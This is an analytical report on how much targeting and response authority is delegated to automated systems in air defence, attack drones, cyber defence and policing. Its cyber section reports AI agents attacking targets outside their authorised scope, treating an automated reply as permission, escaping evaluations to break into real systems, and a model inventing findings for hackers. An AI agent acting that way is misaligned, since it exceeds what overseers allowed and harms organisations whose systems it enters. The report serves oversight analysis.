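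Hawley says that the tactical director either didn't know or didn't remember that the order would cause an automatic launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but by his account the operators' training left out this warning and emphasised drills over judgment, and unit culture encouraged "trusting the system without question". Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control.

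Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing after the shootdowns recommended manual operation and urged units to avoid "autonomous fire units". In air defence, that phrase usually means batteries that have lost contact with headquarters, so it refers more to isolation from other people than to automation.

The US Air Force first responded by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, and Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training by much.

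The Vincennes crew fired despite correct data from their computer, while the Patriot crews fired because their system had misidentified the targets. Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. The crews in both cases needed a quick way to check a report against a separate source.

### Whether supervision is control

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that decades of automation in air defence have gradually reduced meaningful human control over specific uses of force. It draws on a catalogue of 28 systems and on failures including the downing of Flight 655. Bode's later paper adds that these systems can be too complex for operators to follow, and that operators with nothing useful to do may suddenly have only a couple of seconds to decide. Hawley, writing from inside the Army, reaches a similar view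 and says that officials treat "positive human control" as little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Human control over these weapons arguably lies in the decision to turn them on, more than in the operator's last few seconds before firing. A captain who turns on Phalanx for ten minutes in open sea, against fast objects closing on the ship, has already decided what it may shoot at. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that a human in the loop sometimes makes the results worse, and gives ship self-defence as a possible example.

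I think this reply is right about limits on area and time, which hold even if the software misidentifies everything it detects. Limits on target type are weaker, because the software itself usually has to apply them. In 2003, Patriot's commanders had restricted it to ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but the system had classified both aircraft as missiles, so the limit did not stop it from firing on them.

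### Sentry guns and drones

South Korea's SGR-A1 is an automated sentry gun that targets people rather than aircraft or missiles. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed it for the Demilitarized Zone on the border with North Korea. Prototypes appeared in 2006, and the number deployed is secret. When its cameras detect someone approaching, it asks for a password and checks the reply using voice recognition. If the answer is wrong, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a machine gun. Sources disagree about whether it can shoot without a human order. A 2008 American study described a fully automatic mode, but a Samsung Techwin spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically.

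The usual argument from speed hardly applies here. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about 24 minutes to cover 2 kilometres, roughly the gun's detection range at night, which leaves plenty of time to call an officer. The stronger motive is probably a shortage of soldiers for a 250-kilometre border. The gun treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy, although a defector or a surrendering soldier might not know the password.

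Small drones create time pressure through their numbers. A drone flying at 40 metres a second and detected 2 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If twenty arrive together, an operator has two and a half seconds for each, minus the time the weapon needs to work. Yet these drones also appear over bases at home, where other aircraft may be nearby.

The Pentagon's latest guidance, a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 5 November 2026, tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). They must report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Completed legal reviews also go to the task force's legal adviser and then to the Pentagon's general counsel.

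The memo aims to speed up the buying and fielding of these weapons, which is separate from who approves each shot, but it could affect how well officials examine a weapon before crews have to supervise it. If an official rejects a system because it confuses drones with light aircraft, that refusal also goes on record as a risk of inaction.

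## Drones and loitering munitions that complete an attack on their own

Attack drones have taken over parts of the pilot's job because their radio links fail, whereas air defence batteries fire by themselves mainly because a person would be too slow. The most common type of attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries explosives and is steered by a pilot using live video from its camera. The pilot needs a working link until the drone hits its target, but jammers can break the link, as can a hill or a row of houses when the drone descends.

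Engineers have therefore moved functions from the pilot to the drone one at a time.

| Function | What the software does | The human's last decision | Can someone call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised flight | Keeps the drone level and at a steady height | Steering into this truck | Yes, while the link works |
| Navigation without satellite signals | Compares the ground below with stored images | The route and destination | Only if a link remains |
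| Lock-on | Follows an object that the pilot has marked | Choosing this truck | Yes, while the link works |
| Pursuit after jamming | Continues the same attack without a link | Choosing this truck | No |
| Target recognition | Labels objects in the video | Choosing one of the labelled objects | Yes, while the link works |
| Search and selection | Looks for certain kinds of object in an area and attacks one | Setting the area, time and target type | Only if someone is watching over a link |
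| Coordination | Divides tasks among several drones | Permission for the group, or its launch | Depends on the link and the design |

Lock-on and pursuit make up terminal guidance, which steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. The pilot draws a box around a target, such as a truck, on the screen. The software stores the image inside the box, finds the most similar patch in each new frame and steers the drone to keep that patch in the centre. It doesn't need to recognise the patch as a truck, so smoke or a passing vehicle can shift the lock to something else. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

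A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 500 metres to its target in 25 seconds. If jamming starts during that time, nobody can call off the attack, but the pilot has at least seen and chosen the target.

Target recognition uses a model trained on labelled images and can find targets the pilot has missed. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, by Мартищенко, quotes a user who said that the AI can spot a target a kilometre away and draw a square around it when the operator may not see it. A pilot who approves a target they cannot see is relying only on the machine's information.

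Once a drone can recognize trucks and steer into one that an operator has marked, a programmer can move it to the autonomous stage just by letting the software do the marking.

### Harop, Kargu-2 and the evidence from Libya

Weapons that search for their own targets existed long before current AI. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives at the source without anyone choosing that individual radar. Its successor, Harop, also has a camera and a radio link, so an operator can select a target. Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes Harop, says the operator can also break off the dive. Azerbaijan used Harop against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020.

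The newer weapon, Harop, can therefore leave more of the decision to a person. This is desirable because Harop can attack many more kinds of object. An air defence radar sends out a distinctive signal and few civilians own one, whereas a rocket launcher can look much like a lorry.

The best-known claim that drones hunted people without an operator comes from Libya. In March 2021, the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated the year before. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

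The panel's text does not establish that an autonomous drone killed anyone, although many news reports called this the first such killing. "Remotely engaged" suggests that people were operating at least some of the weapons. The sentence also groups several kinds of weapon together, so it doesn't establish what the Kargu-2 did. "Programmed to attack" describes what the weapons could do, and the panel attributed no particular death to an attack without an operator.

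The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, later said that it can't attack unless an operator presses a button. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the panel published no flight log or recovered software to contradict him. The passage is reasonable evidence that the weapon was in Libya, but weak evidence that a Kargu-2 chose anyone to attack.

### What changed in Ukraine after June 2025

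In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale, and it had good evidence at the time. After almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw". His drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise anything at 500 metres. Both armies were turning to fibre-optic drones, whose thin trailing cable is immune to jamming and keeps the pilot in control until impact.

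The judgement is now out of date for terminal guidance. Trench Art dates large-scale use of this guidance on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025, and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, and that Ukrainian forces used more than 70 AI or computer-vision systems for strikes. The ministry gave no starting figure, so the number of successful strikes can't be calculated from the announcement.

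Drones that search for targets have also reached the front in large numbers. An unnamed defence source said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, or about 110 a day, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet is American and has a range of more than 200 kilometres. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes said that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026).

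It is less clear how many Hornets chose their own targets. Rozouvan's source said most of the strikes used "AI guidance and targeting", which could include flights where an operator picked the truck on a video screen. A Russian security source quoted in the same article said most Ukrainian drones fly autonomously on programmed routes, while operators still control some of those sent against valuable targets. But a drone on a programmed route may fly to fixed coordinates without selecting a target.

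The Ukrainian ministry says a human still makes the decision to strike. This could be true of every Hornet if launching one towards an area counts as that decision.

Ukraine has also tested systems it describes as fully autonomous. Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* reports that the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the systems had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. Outsiders can hardly check the claim about civilians while Russia holds the territory.

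Russia was testing such drones by May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian expert's report that small groups of drones were selecting targets without an operator's authorisation, with 30 to 50 drones launched a day. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interviewee said in October that it was still hard to speak of mass use by Russia, though he admitted he didn't have the full picture. He said Ukrainians were discovering a new Russian device every two or three weeks.

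### How often guided drones hit

Most published hit rates come from people who use or sell the drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises figures from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives different figures. The last column is calculated from these rates.

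| Source | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with AI guidance | Drones needed per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, from CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | 5–10 without, 1.3–1.4 with |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | 2–3.3 without, 1.3 with |

The two sources give nearly the same hit rate for guided drones but different rates for ordinary ones, so the improvement could be anywhere from 1.6-fold to eightfold. The rate for ordinary drones depends on the pilot's skill, the amount of jamming, and whether a drone that crashes soon after launch counts as a miss. Crews may also save their guided drones for clearer targets. Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison, with both types sent against similar targets under the same jamming.

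Hits are also harder to count once a drone loses its link to the operator. Drone video confirmed all 819,737 strikes that Ukraine claimed for its FPV and bomber drones in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). A drone that attacks after losing its link can't send back video of the impact, so a second drone has to film it.

The ministry's 2026 trial, run with the state-backed defence technology cluster Brave1, was better controlled. Drones from seven companies flew 2 kilometres, locked on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and tried to hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting it at least twice in three attempts. A year earlier, that manufacturer had said FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at this distance, so the technology has improved.

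But two hits out of three is a loose standard. A system that hits half the time would pass the test half the time, and one that hits 80 percent of the time would pass about nine times in ten. Six passes from seven companies suggest that most of the systems hit more than half the time in test conditions, but they don't confirm the 80 percent that others report from combat.

A high hit rate can also include strikes on the wrong targets. If a pilot locks on to a farmer's lorry and the drone destroys it, the strike counts as a hit because the guidance worked.

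### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe no person chose the final target.

The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. One of them was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found terrain images for navigation on the computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike, along with code that they said showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

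The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call off its attack. It doesn't show that the drone selected a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The code is better evidence of target selection, but the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of the code. The New York Times reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and their article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people.

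The investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick out a target there, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, called these the first documented civilian deaths of this kind.

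If that account is right, the immediate cause was that the drone failed to avoid a wall, and the software may never have started choosing a target. A person had already decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. A pilot watching the video might have turned away on seeing the student, or might have avoided the wall and hit the petrol station.

### Approving a launch, an area or a class of target

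A pilot who locks an FPV drone on to a truck has approved an attack on that truck. The operator in Zaporizhzhia apparently approved a launch towards a place and left the exact point of impact to the software. A commander who sends a munition to hunt for rocket launchers approves an area and a class of target, and may never learn which vehicle it attacked.

The law of war requires distinction (directing attacks only at fighters and military objects) and proportionality. Both depend on facts that can change after launch, as does the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

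Suppose the commander studies her ten-kilometre square at noon and sees two launchers and no civilian traffic. The munition takes 100 minutes to fly 200 kilometres at 120 kilometres an hour, then searches for up to two hours. When it dives, her information could be 3 hours and 40 minutes old. By then, one launcher's crew may have surrendered and a bus may have stopped beside the other.

Civilian lorries may also have arrived. If the munition passes three of them before it finds a launcher, and the software mistakes 3 percent of lorries for launchers, about 9 percent of flights will end in an attack on a civilian vehicle. At 100 flights a day, that would be about nine such attacks daily. Human approval could prevent them only if somebody were monitoring the munition through a working link.

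Defenders of these weapons can fairly compare a drone that chases a locked truck for 25 seconds without a link to an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either. The comparison is weaker for a munition that searches for a long time. A shell lands soon after firing, at or near a place the commander has assessed, while the munition can attack hours later, anywhere in the square it is searching.

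Tighter engagement limits reduce this problem. A five-kilometre square searched for one hour has a quarter of the area and half the search time of a ten-kilometre square searched for two, or an eighth as much when area and time are multiplied. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that relied on a human-drawn map when it chose its target. A commander can use such a map to exclude a village or a busy road.

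The drone still has to determine its position. An analyst interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could have a system error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

Limits on target type depend on the software recognising targets correctly, as they did with Patriot. Software may be able to identify a tank from its shape, but a lorry carrying shells can look the same as one carrying flour. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand the situation as an operator would.

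Proportionality is harder still, because it also depends on how much an attack would achieve. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a town is worth far more than destroying one that its crew has abandoned. A commander could program the munition not to attack if it detects more than a certain number of people nearby. But like the fixed casualty limits in Gaza, this would treat both launchers as equally valuable.

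The approval therefore has to cover what the drone does after losing its link. It might abandon the attack, continue towards the truck that the pilot chose, or search for another target. Continuing carries out the pilot's decision to attack that truck, while searching again leaves the software to choose a new target.

Ukrainian law did not define autonomy as of March 2025, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The military will decide in each mission whether to use the automatic function of the guidance modules tested in 2026, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). This lets commanders consider whether civilians are likely to be present, but it also leaves the choice to the people under the most pressure to strike.

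### Swarms and mass production

Drones form a swarm when they share information and divide the work among themselves. British companies developed a swarm of eight quadcopters in four months and tested it in Wales, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*. Two scouts searched ahead while the others tracked targets representing an armoured column. The swarm carried out a simulated bombing after an operator gave permission.

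One approval can cover several attacks. If an operator approves a strike on a column of six vehicles and software assigns the drones, she has to notice any ambulance in the column before she approves, because she may not get another chance to exclude it. She keeps more of the decision if she approves six vehicles she has seen than if she approves any vehicles the drones find.

Armies can use drones in huge numbers without letting them select targets. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the roughly two million drones it produced that year. In 2026 its forces captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder notes that unmanned systems aren't necessarily autonomous, and that people remotely controlled the ground robots in a comparable operation in December 2024.

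Pilots limit how many drones an army can fly, but perhaps less than expected. If each flight takes a pilot 20 minutes, 1,000 flights a day need 333 hours of work, or 42 pilots working eight-hour shifts, and 10,000 flights need about 420 pilots. Large numbers alone are therefore a weak reason to remove the pilot from the choice of target, and jamming and long distances are better reasons.

The United States is setting up organisations to buy and use drones on a large scale. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts.

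A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to nominate the command's first permanent commander by 7 January 2027. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

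The Pentagon is far behind Ukraine in drone numbers. NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that its main programme would have ordered just under 200,000 drones by February 2027. He estimated that Ukraine produces about 500,000 FPV drones a month, which means it makes 200,000 in about 12 days.

Despite the command's name, remotely piloted drones could fulfil the mission in the memo, which calls for "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" but doesn't require drones that choose their own targets. One of the memo's first deadlines, 4 December 2026, was for telling the armed services which career fields to create for people who work with robots.

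## Cyber defence and cyber operations

Governments have a better case for letting software act alone when it defends a network than when it carries out drone strikes, which can't be undone. Many mistakes in network defence are easy to reverse, and a security team can usually reconnect a wrongly isolated computer within minutes. Speed is the other argument for delegation, as it is in air defence, though network defenders often have more time than the phrase "machine speed" suggests.

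### How quickly an intrusion moves

Attackers increasingly use agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which language models carry out stages of an intrusion. On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that it had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA didn't say how many. It said the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but don't change their methods.

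Most of the published timings are in minutes or hours. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*, the FBI's head of cyber operations said that some attackers using a framework called ARTEX went from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

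Eight minutes is forty times the 12 seconds that the ship's crew had left in the missile example. An analyst who could decide in two minutes would be fast enough, but organisations often take much longer. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can take an hour. Much of that hour is probably spent finding someone with the authority to decide. CISA advises organisations to name in advance the people who may contain an attack, which would shorten the delay without delegating anything to software.

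Volume is harder to deal with. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 publicly exposed ARTEX consoles by early November. If a ministry's software raises 600 alerts during an eight-hour night shift, a single analyst has 48 seconds for each.

### One alert at three stages

Suppose that at 3 a.m. a payroll clerk's laptop starts logging in to servers she has never used.

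At the advisory stage, the software flags unusual logins to a clerk's account. An analyst checks whether the clerk is travelling or the IT department is running an update, then decides what to do.

At the approval-based stage, the software proposes isolating a laptop, which means blocking every connection except the one that security staff use. An analyst approves or refuses. If she is busy with another alert, the laptop stays connected.

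At the autonomous stage, the software isolates the laptop immediately and notifies the analyst, who can reconnect it if the alert was false. Unlike a Patriot operator, an analyst who notices a mistake an hour late can still correct it.

False alarms still disrupt work. Suppose the software isolates 200 laptops a week and only four are compromised. If each of the other 196 users loses half an hour, the ministry loses 98 hours of work. If an analyst instead took an hour to approve each isolation, the four intruders would have four more hours in total inside the network. Whether the delay is worse than the lost work depends on what the intruders could reach from those laptops.

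### Undoing the action and undoing its effects

The table sorts some common responses by how easily staff can reverse them and how much disruption they cause. The last column is a suggestion and doesn't come from an official standard.

| Response | How staff undo it | What it disrupts | Suggested stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | Remove the block | Usually very little | Autonomous |
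| Make a user log in again | The user logs in | A few minutes' work | Autonomous |
| Isolate one laptop | Reconnect it | One person's work | Autonomous, up to a set number |
| Isolate a hospital's records server | Reconnect it | Treatment that depends on the records | Approval-based |
| Patch a power station's control system | Restore the old version, if possible | Possibly the power supply | Approval-based, after testing |
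| Wipe a machine | Restore a backup, if one exists | That machine's work, and any investigation that needs its data | Approval-based |

A technically reversible action can have irreversible effects. Staff can reconnect a hospital server as easily as a laptop, but they can't undo an hour in which doctors had no access to a patient's allergy records. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to make sure they can isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An organisation with a second records server could safely delegate more to AI, because isolating the first would cause less disruption.

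The number of actions also needs a limit. If a faulty update makes 5,000 laptops behave oddly, software that isolates each one will shut down the ministry through 5,000 individually reversible decisions. An attacker could provoke false alerts to cause the same shutdown. A rule that lets the software isolate 20 laptops an hour and then requires approval would limit the damage in both cases, much as engagement limits cap how many attacks a munition can make.

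Such limits matter more when networks are connected. Roughly 600 organisations connect to the US intelligence agencies' shared network, according to Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He warned that without clear limits on autonomous systems, one system's actions could affect every connected network, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*.

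### What government networks automate

Officials have said more about what they want to automate than about what already runs without approval, and they rarely give figures. At the same conference in August 2026, Roger Greenwell of the Defense Information Systems Agency said the intelligence community was working with industry to build tools that patch systems as new vulnerabilities appear. He also said national security missions can't tolerate outages, which is a reason both to want automatic patches and to be cautious about them. Mark Chatelain of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said systems that respond within microseconds were among the things his agency still found difficult.

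Automatic isolation also depends on something raising an alert. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes tests in which CISA staff played the attackers at two critical infrastructure organisations. At the first, they took over several workstations and spread to other systems without the security team flagging them. At the second, the security team caught and isolated the initial intrusion attempt. Two organisations can't represent the whole sector, but a faster response wouldn't have helped the first one unless it had detected the intrusion.

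Elastic found that two-thirds of security teams lose a full day each week combining data from disconnected tools. The company has an interest in selling a solution, but if the figure is roughly right, many teams could save time by automating evidence collection before they automate any decision.

### Who accepts an AI-written patch?

The AI Cyber Challenge tested how much of the repair work software can do alone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the contest over two years, and seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems had to find and patch flaws, most of them planted by experts, in real open-source software. The teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

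Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68 percent of the total, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. In a later analysis, *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched.

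DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its slides, in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, define a successful task as a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of a report, or a bundle of these, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure includes seven systems working on the same flaws, so one good system might cost much less.

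The contest also showed why a person should examine a patch that has passed every automatic test. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general patching agents and had experts review the patches that passed. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped crashes without fixing the cause, and one made an image-processing program produce the wrong colours at the edges. Even the more accurate finalists got 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong.

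DARPA's organisers checked the patches by hand after the contest's final. Outside the contest, a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a patch, and each organisation that uses the software decides whether to install it. An AI system can therefore write a patch autonomously, but repairing the software remains approval-based.

By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to use the tools. Theori, which came third, had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators couldn't get internal permission, and many have customised equipment on which patches are hard to test. A known flaw stays open while they wait, but a bad patch to a control system could cause the same kind of outage as an attack.

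### Who authorises an offensive operation

Offensive operations need authority from much higher up. In the United States, the president can delegate authority for military cyber operations to the defense secretary, and a classified 2018 memorandum made this easier. Covert action by an intelligence agency requires a separate presidential finding. In the United Kingdom, the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agency GCHQ jointly run the National Cyber Force, which works under ministers' authority. When British intelligence agencies hack devices to collect information, an independent judicial commissioner must generally also approve the minister's warrant.

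In August 2026 President Trump announced that federal law enforcement agencies could work with private firms on offensive operations against foreign hackers who target the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy*. If such a firm uses AI agents, the government will have to decide whether its approval of an operation also covers what the agents may do by themselves.

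Senior officials usually can't approve every command in an operation, so they set its purpose, targets and permitted effects. An AI agent can work inside those limits, much as a munition works inside the square a commander sets. Directive 3000.09 wouldn't require senior review of the agent because it excludes cyber capabilities.

### How GTG-1002 divided the work

The most detailed public account of such a division of labour is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes hackers whom Anthropic caught misusing its Claude model. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, which targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful.

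Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. They approved the move from examining a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

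The hackers therefore still made the decisions that escalated the operation, but they relied on the AI's account to do so. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the hackers had to check its claims. An official approving the next step of a government operation from a similar summary would need independent evidence for the same reason.

Outside experts doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, a security researcher quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), didn't believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. The article also questioned the value of the automation when so few of the attacks succeeded. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical traces that others could check, according to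 heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

Anthropic also based its estimate of 80 to 90 percent on activity on its own service. The estimate would leave out any work the hackers did elsewhere, so the AI's true share could be lower. The incidents CISA reported a year later add evidence that AI can automate much of an intrusion, but they don't confirm Anthropic's percentage.

### Whether agents stay within their scope

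Limits on an agent are useful only if it keeps to them. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated targets outside its authorised scope in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had tested the model before release, with safeguards switched off.

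The model often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Because an agent may interpret an ambiguous answer as a yes, an approval-based system has to block the action until a named person authorises it.

AISI cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports that in its evaluations Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, whereas AISI found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often. Both results could be right because the tests differed, but a government couldn't safely use either to predict how an agent would behave on the government's network.

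AISI reported in August that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs during one of its routine cyber evaluations. Nine of the 10 were apparently among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

Agents have also reached real systems. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

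Instructions are a weak way to limit an agent's scope. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. A firewall that blocks connections to unapproved addresses doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions, but somebody has to configure it correctly, and a capable agent may find a way around it. AISI warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve.

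In May 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and their partners in allied countries told organisations to establish exactly what an AI agent can reach before giving it access, and to check again as its reach changes. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, says that few agencies can produce an inventory of this kind on demand, though he works for a company that sells security products. Without one, a ministry might tell its defensive agent to isolate only laptops, unaware that the agent's account can also shut down every server.

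## Policing, borders and watchlists

Police forces and border agencies delegate decisions to AI in the same three ways as armies. When they make a mistake, someone usually loses their freedom or cannot travel. These mistakes leave better evidence than military ones, because someone wrongly arrested can sue and make the detective explain what she checked.

Face recognition can be used at all three stages. At the advisory stage, a detective uploads a still of a thief from a shop's camera, and the software returns a ranked list of people who look similar. She decides whether any of them is worth investigating. At the approval-based stage, a camera on a police van compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for and alerts an officer to a possible match. The officer decides whether to stop the person. At the autonomous stage, an airport gate compares a traveller's face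 with his passport photograph, then either opens or sends him to a desk, without an officer making the decision.

At a border, the traveller often bears the consequences of official inaction. If nobody attends to a closed gate, the traveller stays outside the country, whereas a passer-by walks on if an officer misses an alert.

### From an image to an arrest

Face-recognition software converts each face into a string of numbers and scores how similar two strings are. The score isn't the probability that both pictures show the same person. Police usually set a minimum score, and the software discards candidates below it, though some systems return the closest faces however weak the resemblance.

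British police use facial recognition software to search the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. If the software wrongly scores one unrelated face in a million above the match threshold, each search returns 16 or 17 innocent people, and they are the only candidates if the offender isn't in the database.

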